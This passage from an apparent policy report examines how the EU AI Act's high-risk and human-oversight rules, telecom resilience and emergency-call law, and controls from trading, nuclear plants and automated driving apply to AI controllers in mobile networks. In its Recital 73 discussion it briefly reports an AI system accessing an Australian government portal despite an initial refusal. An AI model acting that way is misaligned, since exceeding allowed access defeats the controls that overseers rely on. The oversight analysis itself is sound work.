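A system on the market or in use before 2 December 2027 stays outside the high-risk rules unless its design changes significantly after that date. The exemption applies to a whole type and model, so a supplier that lawfully sold one copy of an rApp before the deadline can keep selling identical copies afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities, which could include the controller of a government-run network for police and firefighters, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

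This exemption fits network software badly because suppliers update it constantly. The AI Act's recitals equate a significant change with a "substantial modification", meaning one that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. An older rApp never had an assessment under the Act, so it is hard to tell whether retraining its model on new traffic would count. The exemption also gives operators a reason to keep an old controller when a newer design would be safer.

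Providers of ordinary network AI and the organisations that use it must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of it, although the July amendment clarifies that they need not guarantee any particular level of understanding. An operator could sensibly comply by training operations staff on how an xApp fails.

### Where the draft guidelines draw the line

For infrastructure, the Commission reads "safety component" narrowly. The system must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure against risks that would lead to physical harm or damage. It can do this by detecting danger, preventing or limiting harm, or supervising another system that has a safety function. A system used only for cybersecurity does not count. The European Commission's examples, which McCann FitzGerald sorts into high-risk and not, show what this means in practice:

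| Use of AI | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling fire alarms in a cloud computing centre | Yes | Prevents direct damage to the building and harm to people |
| Optimising a network, predicting its load or managing fault tickets | No | Improves service but has no direct safety function |
| Monitoring road traffic and adjusting traffic lights | Yes | Directly affects road safety |
| Analysing traffic flow without changing anything | No | Provides information only |
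| Forecasting imbalances in an electricity grid, under human supervision | No | Has no direct link to the potential harm |

The second row covers most of the network AI described so far. Rakuten Mobile's energy-saving loop, SafeSlice's division of capacity and KDDI's search for the cause of a fault all look like optimisation or support for staff, so none would be high-risk on the Commission's reading.

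The line is less clear than it appears in the table. In the electricity examples, AI that looks for anomalies is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions, such as shutdown procedures, but not if it finds anomalies for a person to check. A system that warns a telecom control centre about a failing core router could fit either description.

The examples also come from a draft, on which the Commission consulted until 23 July 2026 (Osborne Clarke, *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification*, 2026). Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance vendor, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final guidelines by the end of the year, but none appear to have come out by early December. The final version will have to take account of the amended definition of a safety component, which became law two months after the draft. The guidelines will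 not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission can also add new uses to Annex III, which it must review every year.

### The only emergency coverage in a valley

The hardest case for this test is an AI system that was not built for safety but whose mistakes could lead to deaths. Suppose a designated critical entity uses an rApp that saves electricity by putting low-traffic cells to sleep, and one of those cells provides the only emergency coverage in a valley.

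The argument that the rApp is not high-risk starts from its purpose. Under the amended definition, a component fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The amendment's recitals exclude systems meant solely for performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation, and the draft guidelines also exclude network optimisation. A sleeping cell is also physically undamaged, and someone comes to harm only if they have an emergency before it wakes. The draft guidelines exclude the electricity forecasts in the table even though a wrong forecast could destabilise the grid.

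The opposite argument rests on the consequences of the rApp failing. The second part of the definition, which is an alternative to the first, covers any component whose failure endangers health and safety. Similarly, the exclusion for optimisation in Article 6 of the amended Act does not cover a system whose failure would endanger people. Both SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) support this reading. The exclusion is also limited to systems used solely for "non-safety related aspects" of optimisation, and whether a valley can call an ambulance plainly concerns safety. One of the Commission's examples also supports the argument, since it lists obstructed ambulances among the direct and immediate risks of a malfunctioning traffic controller.

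Neither argument works in its extreme form. Almost any controller with power over a cell could block an emergency call if it failed badly enough, so if that possibility alone made a system high-risk, the exclusion for optimisation would rarely apply in telecoms. But if purpose alone decided the matter, the second part of the definition would have no effect.

A more workable test is whether anything else would protect callers if the rApp failed. Similar reasoning already appears in places in the draft guidelines. They exclude a tool that predicts when gas pipelines will need maintenance because the existing safety systems work independently of it, and a tool that forecasts electricity demand because other systems handle the core safety functions.

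On this reading, whether the rApp is high-risk depends on the guardrail. Suppose a fixed rule outside the AI blocks every command that would remove the valley's last emergency coverage, including one that turns the cell's power down to almost nothing. A mistake by the rApp could then slow downloads but not cut off emergency calls, so the rApp would probably not be high-risk. Without that rule, the wording of the amended Act suggests that the rApp would be high-risk, and the Act takes precedence over the draft's examples. Because the high-risk rules do not apply yet, no court has had to choose between the two readings.

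The operator would then have to classify the guardrail as well. A fixed rule is not an AI system, but a learned validator designed to catch dangerous shutdowns has a purpose that matches the Act's definition of a safety function. The Commission's narrower test might still exclude the validator, because it protects callers rather than the physical network. If the test does not exclude it, the validator could be high-risk even though the rApp it checks is not.

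An operator might be tempted to remove the validator to avoid the extra duties, which would make the network less safe and could make the rApp high-risk instead. A fixed rule avoids this problem and suits the task, because ordinary software can look up which cells are the last to cover an area, provided the operator keeps its coverage map up to date.

### Duties that apply with or without the AI Act

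Telecom law applies equally whether a person, a script or a language model changed the network. It focuses on how well the operator prepared, whether emergency calls work and how quickly the operator reports outages.

#### Security and recovery

The EU's main law here is the NIS2 Directive, which covers public telecom networks of every size. Although it is a cybersecurity law, it requires operators to prepare for faults and mistakes as well as attacks. They must handle incidents, keep backups, plan for disaster recovery and assess whether their measures work. Management must approve and oversee these measures, and can be liable for failures. Management is therefore legally responsible for the limits on an AI controller, even if the controller is not high-risk.

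In the UK, the Communications Act 2003, as amended in 2021, requires operators to identify and reduce the risk of "security compromises" and prepare for them. The term includes anything that compromises the availability of a network, so a bad update can count. Regulations made in 2022 require operators to keep copies of the information they need to restore normal service. Ofcom's 2024 resilience guidance adds that operators should avoid single points of failure and build in automatic failover, which moves traffic to other equipment when something breaks. Optus's loss of 90 routers is a good reason to test failover on many devices at once.

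American rules leave more to the companies. The FCC thought practices such as peer review and laboratory tests would probably have prevented or reduced AT&T's outage, but these practices are mostly voluntary. Companies that deliver 911 calls to emergency call centres have stricter duties, and must certify each year what they have done about backup power, separate circuit routes and the reliability of their monitoring.

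None of these laws requires a person to approve each network change. An operator can automate changes as long as it can show that it controlled the risk and could recover from a mistake. It would find that difficult to show if nobody had tested its AI controller's fallback mode.

#### Emergency calls

The European Electronic Communications Code requires EU countries to ensure that providers of voice services take "all necessary measures" to keep access to emergency services uninterrupted. Ofcom's general conditions impose nearly the same duty on British providers. In the United States, mobile operators must carry every 911 call that reaches their network, even when the caller is not a customer.

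Under the European and British duties, an operator that let the rApp in the valley switch off the area's only emergency coverage to save electricity could hardly claim to have taken all necessary measures. These duties apply today, regardless of whether the rApp is a safety component or whether a government has designated the operator. They are a stronger reason to install the guardrail than anything in the AI Act.

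The European wording requires operators to take measures but not to guarantee that every call will connect, which no guardrail could do. A regulator can therefore look at what the operator did beforehand, such as reserving capacity and testing whether phones would find another network.

#### Reporting an outage

All three jurisdictions require operators to report serious outages, on different timetables:

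| Law | First report | Later reports |
|---|---|---|
| EU, NIS2 Directive | Within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident | Fuller notification within 72 hours; final report a month after that notification |
| UK, Communications Act 2003 | As soon as reasonably practicable | No fixed timetable in the Act |
| US, FCC rules for mobile networks as of 2025 | Within 120 minutes of discovering a reportable outage | Fuller report within 72 hours; final report within 30 days |

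These deadlines affect what an operator has to record. The final report under NIS2 must include the likely root cause and is due about 33 days after the operator learns of the incident. At the American supercomputing centre described earlier, investigations of successful attacks took an average of 53 days. An operator that has to reconstruct an AI controller's decisions from incomplete logs could easily miss the NIS2 deadline.

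For a high-risk system, the AI Act would require another report, due within two days if the system caused a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

Small outages may never reach a regulator. An American mobile outage generally becomes reportable if it lasts at least 30 minutes and affects at least 900,000 user-minutes, which is the number of users multiplied by the length of the outage in minutes. If the cell in the valley serves 200 people, it would have to stay off for

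900,000 ÷ 200 = 4,500 minutes = 75 hours

before it reached the threshold. There are separate triggers for outages that affect emergency call centres, but the loss of one remote cell would not normally set them off. An AI controller could therefore remove a valley's emergency coverage for two nights without causing a reportable outage. A regulator that relied on these reports to judge whether automated energy saving was safe would miss exactly this kind of failure. It would need to ask operators for their own records of lost emergency coverage.

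#### Suppliers

Companies that write xApps and rApps also have duties under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers most software sold in the EU. Since September 2026, they have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. From 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's high-risk rules begin to apply to Annex III uses, they must also design their products securely and provide security updates. A high-risk AI system that meets these requirements will count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements to the same extent. However, the Cyber Resilience Act deals with security flaws, and an xApp with no known vulnerabilities can still make operational errors, such as putting the wrong cell to sleep.

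## How regulators treat other machines too fast for people

Neither the telecom laws nor Article 14 of the AI Act, which covers human oversight of high-risk systems, sets a time limit within which people must be able to stop an AI controller. The rules for share trading, nuclear power and automated driving do set such time limits. Regulators in these fields accept that a machine will act before anyone can approve the action, so they specify what people must still be able to do and what the company must prove first.

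### Share trading

A trading algorithm can choose which shares to buy or sell and send the orders to an exchange without a person's approval. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) allows this in the EU as long as automatic controls check each order before it leaves the firm. Price collars block orders outside a set price range. Other limits cap the value and size of an order and the number of messages the firm sends. Each order counts towards the limits as soon as the firm sends it. If a strategy repeats more than a set number of times, the system must switch itself off until a designated member of staff restarts it.

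The trader in charge of the algorithm and a risk control team independent of that trader must also monitor trading as it happens. Their systems must raise an alert within five seconds of the event that triggers it, and the firm must then act "as soon as possible". The firm must also be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, which the regulation calls kill functionality. To cancel selectively, it has to know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order.

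Staff can override a limit that has blocked an order only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management team must verify the override and a designated person must authorise it before the order is sent.

Before a trading algorithm goes live, the firm must test it away from the real market, show that it keeps working under stress and set limits on how much it may trade. A person chosen by senior management must authorise the launch. Every year the firm revalidates its systems and tests them at twice the highest message and trade volumes of the previous six months. An algorithm that only suggests trades for people to carry out is exempt from most of the testing rules. Human involvement therefore matters more here than in the AI Act's test for high-risk systems.

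The American equivalent, Rule 15c3-5, leaves more of the detail to the firm. The Securities and Exchange Commission introduced it in *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010). Brokers with direct access to an exchange must have controls reasonably designed to block erroneous orders and orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits for the broker or a customer. The broker must review these controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

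#### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares, had been subject to this rule for a year when its order router failed on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the failure in detail.

Knight had installed new code on the router in stages over the preceding days. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. That server still held a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders carried a marker that activated it. The function split a customer's order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop once it had bought or sold enough shares. But in 2005 Knight had moved the counter that tracked those shares without retesting the function, so the server kept sending orders.

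In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders became 4 million trades in 397 million shares. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million.

The account that collected these positions had a limit of $2 million, but exceeding it did not block any orders. The positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so at that pace an automatic block would have stopped the trading within a second.

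Knight's main monitoring tool relied entirely on people. It raised no alerts, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened but could not quickly tell where they came from.

Knight had an earlier chance to prevent the loss. From 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that named the router and the old function. The market opened at 9:30, so staff had almost an hour and a half to intervene before the first bad trade. Knight had not designed the e-mails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

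Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technology team tried to repair the router while it was still trading, and removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. This activated the old function on those servers too.

A fast alert would have helped only if somebody had been ready to cut the connection. At the average pace, about 7,400 trades would have gone through before an alert at five seconds. Even the hypothetical telecom supervisor, who needs 7 minutes and 40 seconds to respond, would have stopped the router after about 680,000 trades, a sixth of the total.

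Knight's staff had listed the company's controls and confirmed that they worked, but had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when another system traded on test data, and had fixed only that system. The chief executive had signed the yearly certificate, but it mistakenly stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, when it should have stated that its controls complied. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, the first that the SEC (2013) brought under the rule. A telecom regulator would learn more from watching an operator's limits block a bad command than from reading a list of those limits.

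### Nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators assume that people will not help at first when a fault occurs. In Britain, any fault that needs a response within about 30 minutes should trigger protection automatically, according to *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation. The protection must then keep the plant safe for about 30 minutes without action by control room staff.

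After that, a safety analysis may count on staff if it meets a condition much like the one for a telecom supervisor:

time to detect and alert + the longer of 30 minutes and the time to understand and decide + time to act < time until the safety system must start

The nuclear rule differs in setting a minimum of 30 minutes for understanding the problem and choosing a response. The invented telecom supervisor spent six minutes on this, so applying the rule would raise the total from 7 minutes 40 seconds to 31 minutes 40 seconds. A supervisor with half an hour to deal with slow downloads in a suburb would therefore no longer count as a safeguard.

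The figure is a design rule that makes companies build protection with enough capacity. Its premise is that staff are most likely to make mistakes just after a fault, when they are under stress and facing many alarms. ONR says the figure does not come from a systematic study of how long staff need. ONR also measures the time from the alarm, while in the joint reference levels of western European regulators it runs from the fault itself. The difference would matter in a telecom network, where a 15-minute counter can delay the alarm. The British principles behind the rule are under review, and a draft of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) is out for consultation.

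Work outside the control room takes longer. The IAEA, the international nuclear agency, gives 30 minutes for control room actions and 60 minutes for actions elsewhere in the plant as examples of minimum times. The company must justify the times it uses for each reactor design. When the control room orders work elsewhere in the plant, ONR expects the analysis to allow 30 minutes for diagnosis, plus time for communication, travel and the work itself.

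#### How a plant proves that there is enough time

The company has to establish the time available and the time needed separately. It finds the first by modelling how the fault develops and how the plant responds, and the second by analysing each step of the task, running simulations or observing staff. Both estimates should be cautious. ONR also considers it good practice to vary the timings to see whether a small delay could make the outcome much worse.

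The assumptions about equipment are pessimistic too. The cautious analysis described in the IAEA's guidance assumes that ordinary control systems do nothing to reduce the harm, and includes them only where they would make it worse. It also assumes that, besides the original fault, one component fails in the protection needed to respond to it. A network operator using this method would assume that the AI controller is no help and that, for example, one of its validators is offline.

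A company can rely on staff sooner than the rule normally allows if it justifies doing so, and the European reference levels then require clear written procedures that staff regularly practise in a full simulator. ONR gives the example of a crane driver who is already at the controls, can see what has gone wrong and whose response is always to stop the crane, but few faults in a telecom control centre are that simple.

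Staff may start a safety system early, but during the 30 minutes they should not be able to disable one that is responding correctly to a real demand. They may step in if it fails to work properly.

### Automated lane keeping

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that steer, accelerate and brake by themselves within a lane, at up to 130 kilometres per hour. They may do this only on roads that prohibit pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. While the system is active, it does all the driving and must manage every situation, including its own failures. The driver does not have to supervise it, but can override it and must be available to take over on request.

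The request follows a fixed sequence:

1. The car asks the driver to take over and keeps driving. Any entertainment on its built-in displays stops.
2. After four seconds at the latest, the warning becomes stronger and includes something the driver can feel, such as a vibration.
3. If the driver has still not responded, the car starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, no earlier than ten seconds after the request. It switches on its hazard lights, brakes gently and stops in its lane or, if it can change lanes safely, in a better place.

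At 130 kilometres per hour, a car travels about 360 metres in ten seconds. Stopping adds about 160 metres if the car brakes at 4 metres per second squared, normally the limit for the stopping manoeuvre. The car therefore has to drive itself safely for more than half a kilometre after asking the driver to take over. It can slow down earlier, and after a severe failure it can start the stopping manoeuvre at once. If a collision is imminent, it brakes or swerves without waiting for the driver.

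The car also checks that the driver is available to take over. It must have detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or head movement, in the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it warns the driver, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it signals the driver to take over.

Neither the car nor the nuclear plant depends on a person to respond within the time allowed, which is at least ten seconds in the car and 30 minutes in the plant. If the driver does nothing, the car stops. The greater risk may be a driver who takes over before understanding the situation. The students' 12-second delay in simulated air traffic control was longer than the car's minimum waiting period. The regulation reduces this risk by requiring the car to check that a driver who has taken hold of the wheel is also paying attention, for instance that they are looking at the road, before it hands over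 control.

Before selling the car, the manufacturer must have the design approved. A testing body, called a technical service, audits the manufacturer's safety approach and tests the car on a track and on public roads. In situations where the regulation sets no specific test, the car must perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. Once on the road, the car records every request for the driver to take over, the reason for it and the software version.

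### What carries over to telecom networks

| Condition | Used in | In a telecom network |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic limits on every action | Trading | Carries over for anything software can count in advance |
| A stopped system stays off until a person restarts it | Trading, driving | Carries over if a fallback mode keeps the service running |
| Alert within five seconds | Trading | Carries over for a few critical signals, such as failed emergency calls |
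| No reliance on people for the first 30 minutes | Nuclear | The principle carries over, but the number needs its own evidence |
| The machine acts alone only while a person is available | Driving | Carries over, but staff must be free as well as present |
| The machine stops if nobody answers | Driving | Does not carry over |

Alerts within five seconds would not be practical for every network measurement. A trading firm can tell at once that an order has exceeded a limit, but a telecom detector that flags harmful-looking patterns would mostly produce false alarms, however fast it was. It would be reasonable to expect an operator to alert its own staff to a run of failed emergency calls within five seconds, but the operator could no longer rely on 15-minute counters for this.

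#### Many decisions at once

Trading is the closest to telecom networks in the number of automated decisions, and its most useful idea is to count all orders together against one limit. An operator's cap on sleeping cells should likewise cover all its xApps and rApps together. But while money can be added up across orders, the effect of sleeping cells depends on where they are. Fifty in a city may be harmless, while one in a valley may leave people there unable to call an ambulance. The operator therefore needs a limit for each area as well as a total.

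A nuclear company can study each important fault in one plant. A telecom operator could not do this for every cell, but it could study a short list of serious harms, such as an area losing its last emergency coverage, the core network failing or every phone reconnecting at once.

A driver has only one car to take over, but one fault in a control centre can send hundreds of cases to a handful of people. Their availability is therefore better measured by how long a new case would have to wait than by whether they are awake at their desks. If the wait grew too long, the operator could suspend AI actions that rely on staff to catch mistakes and can safely be delayed, such as putting more cells to sleep.

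#### Several suppliers

The European Commission's trading rules cover software from other companies. A firm is fully responsible for algorithms it buys and must know enough about them to meet its obligations. When a firm lets clients trade through its connection, every client order must pass through limits that the firm controls and only the firm can change, even if the client has already checked the order. A telecom regulator could apply both rules to xApps almost unchanged. xTRUCE's rigid limits already work in a similar way.

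Approving each product separately, as in Regulation 157, would work less well for networks. One manufacturer is responsible for the whole car, and the approval covers every car of the same type. But networks differ from one another, and an xApp that passes its tests alone may behave badly alongside one with the opposite goal. The operator would have to test the combination it runs and repeat the test whenever a supplier changed its part.

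The UN's newer rules for fully driverless cars are a better model. A UN forum adopted them on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules require the manufacturer to make a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe. According to a report of the forum's March session, published on GlobalAutoRegs, the drafts relied more on this case, the manufacturer's safety management and in-service monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests. A telecom operator could make a safety case for its own network and update it as the network changes. But the company writes the case itself, just as Knight assessed its own controls, so someone independent has to look for what it left out.

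#### No harmless stop

Unlike a telephone network, neither a car nor a trading firm has to keep serving the public after it stops. A car can usually stop at the side of the road, and a trading firm can cancel its orders. Cancelling does not undo trades that have already happened, however, and the EU rules require the firm to be able to shut an algorithm down without disrupting the market.

In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States and allied countries published joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. The guidance calls for human oversight and for systems that fail safely, which raises the same difficulty. The advice is sound for a pump that can simply stop, but a telecom operator first has to work out which services must continue.

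A nuclear reactor is the better comparison because it is still dangerous after shutdown. The fuel stays hot, and the safety systems have to keep removing the heat. Engineers therefore design the shutdown so that cooling continues, with enough capacity to run without help. The telecom equivalent is a fallback mode that starts automatically and carries emergency calls for as long as staff need to repair the fault. BT's standby platform for 999 calls would have met neither requirement.

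Thirty minutes would be too short for such a fallback. AT&T needed almost two hours for its main repair, and Optus more than six. Operators should base the fallback's length on their own drills and past outages, and include the time engineers need to travel to sites they cannot reach remotely.

The stress test from trading would also need a different load, because twice the peak of the past six months may fall well short of the surge of registrations after an outage like AT&T's. The test should use that surge or show that the network can admit phones in batches.

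The nuclear rule against disabling a working safety system is harder to copy. A strict ban might have prolonged the AWS outage, in which engineers had to turn off an automatic protection. But guardrails would offer little protection in an emergency if staff could switch off any that got in their way. The trading rule for blocked orders is a workable compromise. Staff could override a guardrail for one specific action and a limited time if a second person checked it first and the reason was logged.

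## What could count as meaningful human control

Meaningful human control is the standard that people, and not only machines, must determine and answer for what a system does. The nearest equivalent in EU law is Article 14 of the AI Act, which covers human oversight but applies only to high-risk systems. Most network AI probably falls outside that class. A telecom regulator could still borrow from Article 14, because it sets out what the people in charge must be able to do.

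### What Article 14 requires

The European Commission's *Article 14*, as consolidated in July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse.

The oversight measures must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the telecom operator that uses it, or do both. For example, the provider of an energy-saving rApp might build in a command that stops the rApp and wakes the sleeping cells, and require the operator to keep somebody on duty who can use it.

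Paragraph 4 lists five abilities that the people assigned to oversight must have, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) to understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- (b) to remain aware that people tend to rely too much on such systems, which the Act calls automation bias
- (c) to interpret the system's output correctly
- (d) to decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output
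- (e) to intervene, or to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure so that it halts in a safe state

Nothing on this list requires a person to approve each action. Paragraph 5 requires this only for systems that identify people remotely from faces or other biometric data. With some exceptions for police and border work, two people must separately confirm a match from such a system before anyone acts on it. Since the legislators wrote an approval rule for only one kind of system, Article 14 probably doesn't require approval in general, though an arrangement without it isn't necessarily sufficient.

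The Act's recitals explain its articles but create no duties of their own. Under *Recital 73*, oversight measures should, where appropriate, guarantee that the system has built-in constraints it cannot override and that it responds to the person operating it. The people who oversee it need competence, training and authority, as well as information that helps them decide whether, when and how to step in.

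This comes close to describing a guardrail. xTRUCE's two rigid layers would fit the description because no xApp can loosen them. A limit that exists only as an instruction to a language model would not, since the model might not follow it. Pearce mentions a recent incident in which an AI system accessed an Australian government portal despite an initial refusal.

### The five abilities in a fast network

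The four substitutes for approval support these abilities unevenly:

| Ability | Main support | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Understand and monitor | Monitoring and guardrail logs | Tests that show where the AI becomes unreliable |
| Stay aware of over-reliance | None of the four | Training and practice with deliberate errors |
| Interpret the output | Escalation, which provides evidence and time | A way to make sense of decisions that nobody escalates |
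| Disregard, override or reverse | Escalation before the action, rollback after it | Protection from harm that nobody can undo |
| Stop in a safe state | Fallback mode | Repair of what the AI has already changed |

#### Understanding and interpreting

A dashboard can show that an AI controller is performing badly, but it can't warn staff about conditions the controller has never encountered. SafeSlice, for instance, performed worse when the delay limit differed from the one used in training. An operator using a similar controller would need the supplier to disclose the training limit, and operations staff would need to know to take extra care when the limit changes. Guardrail logs can also help. If the share of blocked proposals suddenly doubles, the AI has probably encountered unfamiliar conditions, and staff can find out while the guardrail is still protecting the service.

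In a fast loop, people can interpret only patterns, such as how the division of capacity has shifted over the past hour and which limits constrained it. xTRUCE's certificates help because they identify both the missed target and the limit responsible. In its guideline on human oversight, AESIA (2025), Spain's agency for the supervision of AI, recommends counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have had to be different for the system to reach another result. For example, an rApp might report that it would have left a cell awake if three more phones had been connected. An engineer can check that explanation against the record.

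#### Awareness of over-reliance

Ability (b) is a low standard, because people can know about a weakness and still give in to it. The programmers in the experiment described earlier knew the limits of the automatic checks but still missed most of the hidden faults. Escalation may add to the problem, because a tired engineer may be tempted to accept a recommendation that comes with the case. An operator that relies on escalation therefore has more reason to test its staff.

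#### Overriding and reversing

Whether people can exercise ability (d) in a fast loop depends on what counts as a "particular situation". If every cycle of a 100-millisecond loop counts, no person can intervene before the network acts. But a situation can also last for days. When a river is about to flood, operations staff can suspend energy saving in the valley until the water falls, even though they could never review each of the rApp's decisions. This reading seems sensible, as long as staff can switch off one function in one area. If the only switch disables the AI across the whole country, they will hesitate to use it for one valley.

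Operators can reverse a change to a network setting, but that does not help someone who has already failed to get through to an ambulance service. People have to exercise control over that kind of harm beforehand, by setting a limit on what the system can do or by reserving the decision for themselves.

#### Stopping

A stop button is the easiest of the five to install, but perhaps also the most likely to be overrated. Soldani and colleagues argue that an emergency stop does not satisfy Article 14 for a control loop at autonomy Level 4, because disabling the agents does not restore the state of the network. For example, cells that an rApp has put to sleep stay asleep unless the stop also starts a fallback mode that wakes them.

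According to Soldani and colleagues, an assessor of such a loop would have to examine four things:

- whether a person can reconstruct from the records why the system took an action
- whether the system follows its declared escalation path and confidence threshold
- whether every class of action has somebody responsible for reversing it and a target for recovery
- whether the system enforces the limit on how far an action's effects may spread, or merely advises it

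They acknowledge that they can specify these things but cannot yet show evidence of them for their own design.

Operators have a related duty under Article 26 of the Act. According to the German engineering association VDE, a company that uses a high-risk system must suspend it if risks or malfunctions arise. An operator whose network cannot run without its AI could comply only by causing an outage. AESIA likewise recommends that every system have a mechanism for immediate deactivation, whatever its level of autonomy, and a plan for keeping the service going.

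### Whether an automatic block counts as an override

Sharma uses a table to map the proposed Guard Rail Validation scheme onto the AI Act. For the power to override an output, Sharma lists blocking, escalation and notification, and describes the mechanism as "autonomous override of unsafe outputs". But the Act gives this power to the people assigned to oversight.

Automatic blocking by itself gives an engineer no way to prevent a shutdown that the validators approve but the engineer thinks is dangerous, or to carry out a repair that the validators block. An operator could solve both problems with a manual override, but that would be a separate feature.

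One could argue that an automatic block is a human override exercised in advance. This is convincing for a fixed rule such as "never put the last emergency cell to sleep", because whoever wrote it knew what it would forbid and wanted that result. It is much less convincing when the validator is a learned model, because nobody decided beforehand what it would block.

Other parts of Sharma's scheme support ability (d) better than blocking does. The scheme sends some decisions to people, lets only authenticated staff change the thresholds and weights, and logs every change. Its default rules for conflicts between agents are less reassuring. When two agents request conflicting actions, the scheme compares the importance of the service, the urgency of the action and each agent's past reliability before it applies the operator's own rules. A person's instruction about which rApp should prevail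 therefore matters only if the first three comparisons end in a tie. The operator can change this order and probably should.

The mapping also leaves out two of the five abilities: understanding and monitoring the system, and awareness of automation bias. It starts with interpreting the output, which Sharma labels (a) although it is (c) in the Act. The two missing abilities depend most on training, so an operator that used the table as a checklist could install every feature in it without training its staff.

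Automatic blocking still has some value under Article 14 because it reduces risk, which is the article's stated purpose, and is the kind of built-in constraint that Recital 73 describes. But it can't replace a power that people are supposed to hold.

### Whether overseeing the rules is enough

In *Operator-Controlled 6G* (May 2026), David Soldani of Rakuten Mobile saw a direct tension between Level 4 autonomy, in which software acts without approval, and the Act's demand for human oversight. Soldani proposed that people exercise oversight by setting the objectives, the constraints and the thresholds for escalation, and held that this satisfies the Act without a person approving individual decisions.

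The later paper by Soldani and colleagues is more cautious. It proposes much the same structure, with human authority over exceptions and a tested ability to halt and recover, but claims only that this structure may contribute evidence of compliance, not that it establishes legal conformity by itself. They say the same of security controls based on a report by the standards body ETSI, and add that an auditable system is not necessarily legally sufficient.

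The later position is better. Article 14 concerns what particular people can do with a particular system, and a set of policies can't show that. An operator's policies might set excellent escalation thresholds and put people in charge of exceptions, but if the night shift had a three-hour queue, most exceptions would expire before anyone read them.

AESIA is stricter than either paper. In its guideline, it usually recommends that a person validate every action in high-risk uses, even when there are many, and it advises against relying only on oversight after the fact, because the harm may be hard to reverse. This would in effect ban AI from a 100-millisecond loop. But the guideline isn't binding, and AESIA concedes in it that people often cannot intervene in every action. A person has time to think in both of the guideline's worked examples, which are an insulin pump whose doses a doctor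 validates and a system that proposes welfare payments to an official.

Another principle in the guideline applies better to networks. It holds that the less people can oversee a system, the stricter its checks and governance must be. A telecom operator following this principle would accept an unsupervised fast loop only with stronger guardrails and a better-tested fallback than a supervised loop needs.

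The European standard now in preparation may settle some of this. DIN, the German standards institute, has published the draft's contents list as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). It includes a clause on the time available to react and another titled "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention". It also lists three categories of oversight: continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and retrospective review. The drafters evidently expect that nobody will be able to interrupt some high-risk systems in time, which counts against reading Article 14 as a general requirement for approval. The infeasibility clause could either relax the requirements for such systems or impose extra conditions on them.

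### Required oversight that does not work

All these positions assume that oversight does some good when a company provides it properly. Ben Green disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and compared their requirements with research on how people perform. The evidence suggested that people mostly cannot meet these requirements. Green concluded that such policies create a false sense of security, help to justify flawed algorithms, and let agencies and suppliers shift the blame for harm.

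A small calculation shows how this could happen in a network. Suppose an AI controller would cause 100 harmful incidents a year, and reviewers catch 40 per cent of them, which leaves 60. Reassured by the reviewers, the operator then gives the controller twice as much of the network to run. It now causes 200 incidents, of which 120 get through, so customers are worse off than they were with the smaller system and no reviewers at all. If reviewers catch a share r, their benefit has gone once the operator expands the AI's role by a factor of

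1 ÷ (1 − r)

which for r = 0.4 is about 1.67.

Green studied public authorities, where an official typically judges one person's case at a time. Telecom oversight can depend less on anyone's judgement in the moment, because a fixed guardrail works even when nobody is watching. This difference only partly answers Green, because people still choose the limits and grade the risks, and at Rogers and Optus they graded the risks wrongly.

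A second reply is that weak oversight can still be worth having. A reviewer who catches four mistakes in ten prevents harm, as long as the operator doesn't treat the reviewer as a reason to take more risk. Oversight can also improve. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes it as something a company designs through the tools it provides, the people it selects and trains, and the conditions they work in. Feedback may help too, as it seemed to in the programming experiment.

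These replies address the claim that human oversight is futile, but not Green's proposed remedy, which is to shift the burden of proof to the agency. The agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works, and the public would review that justification before the agency went ahead. A telecom regulator could adopt the demand for evidence without accepting the rest of Green's argument.

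### A limit set months before the decision

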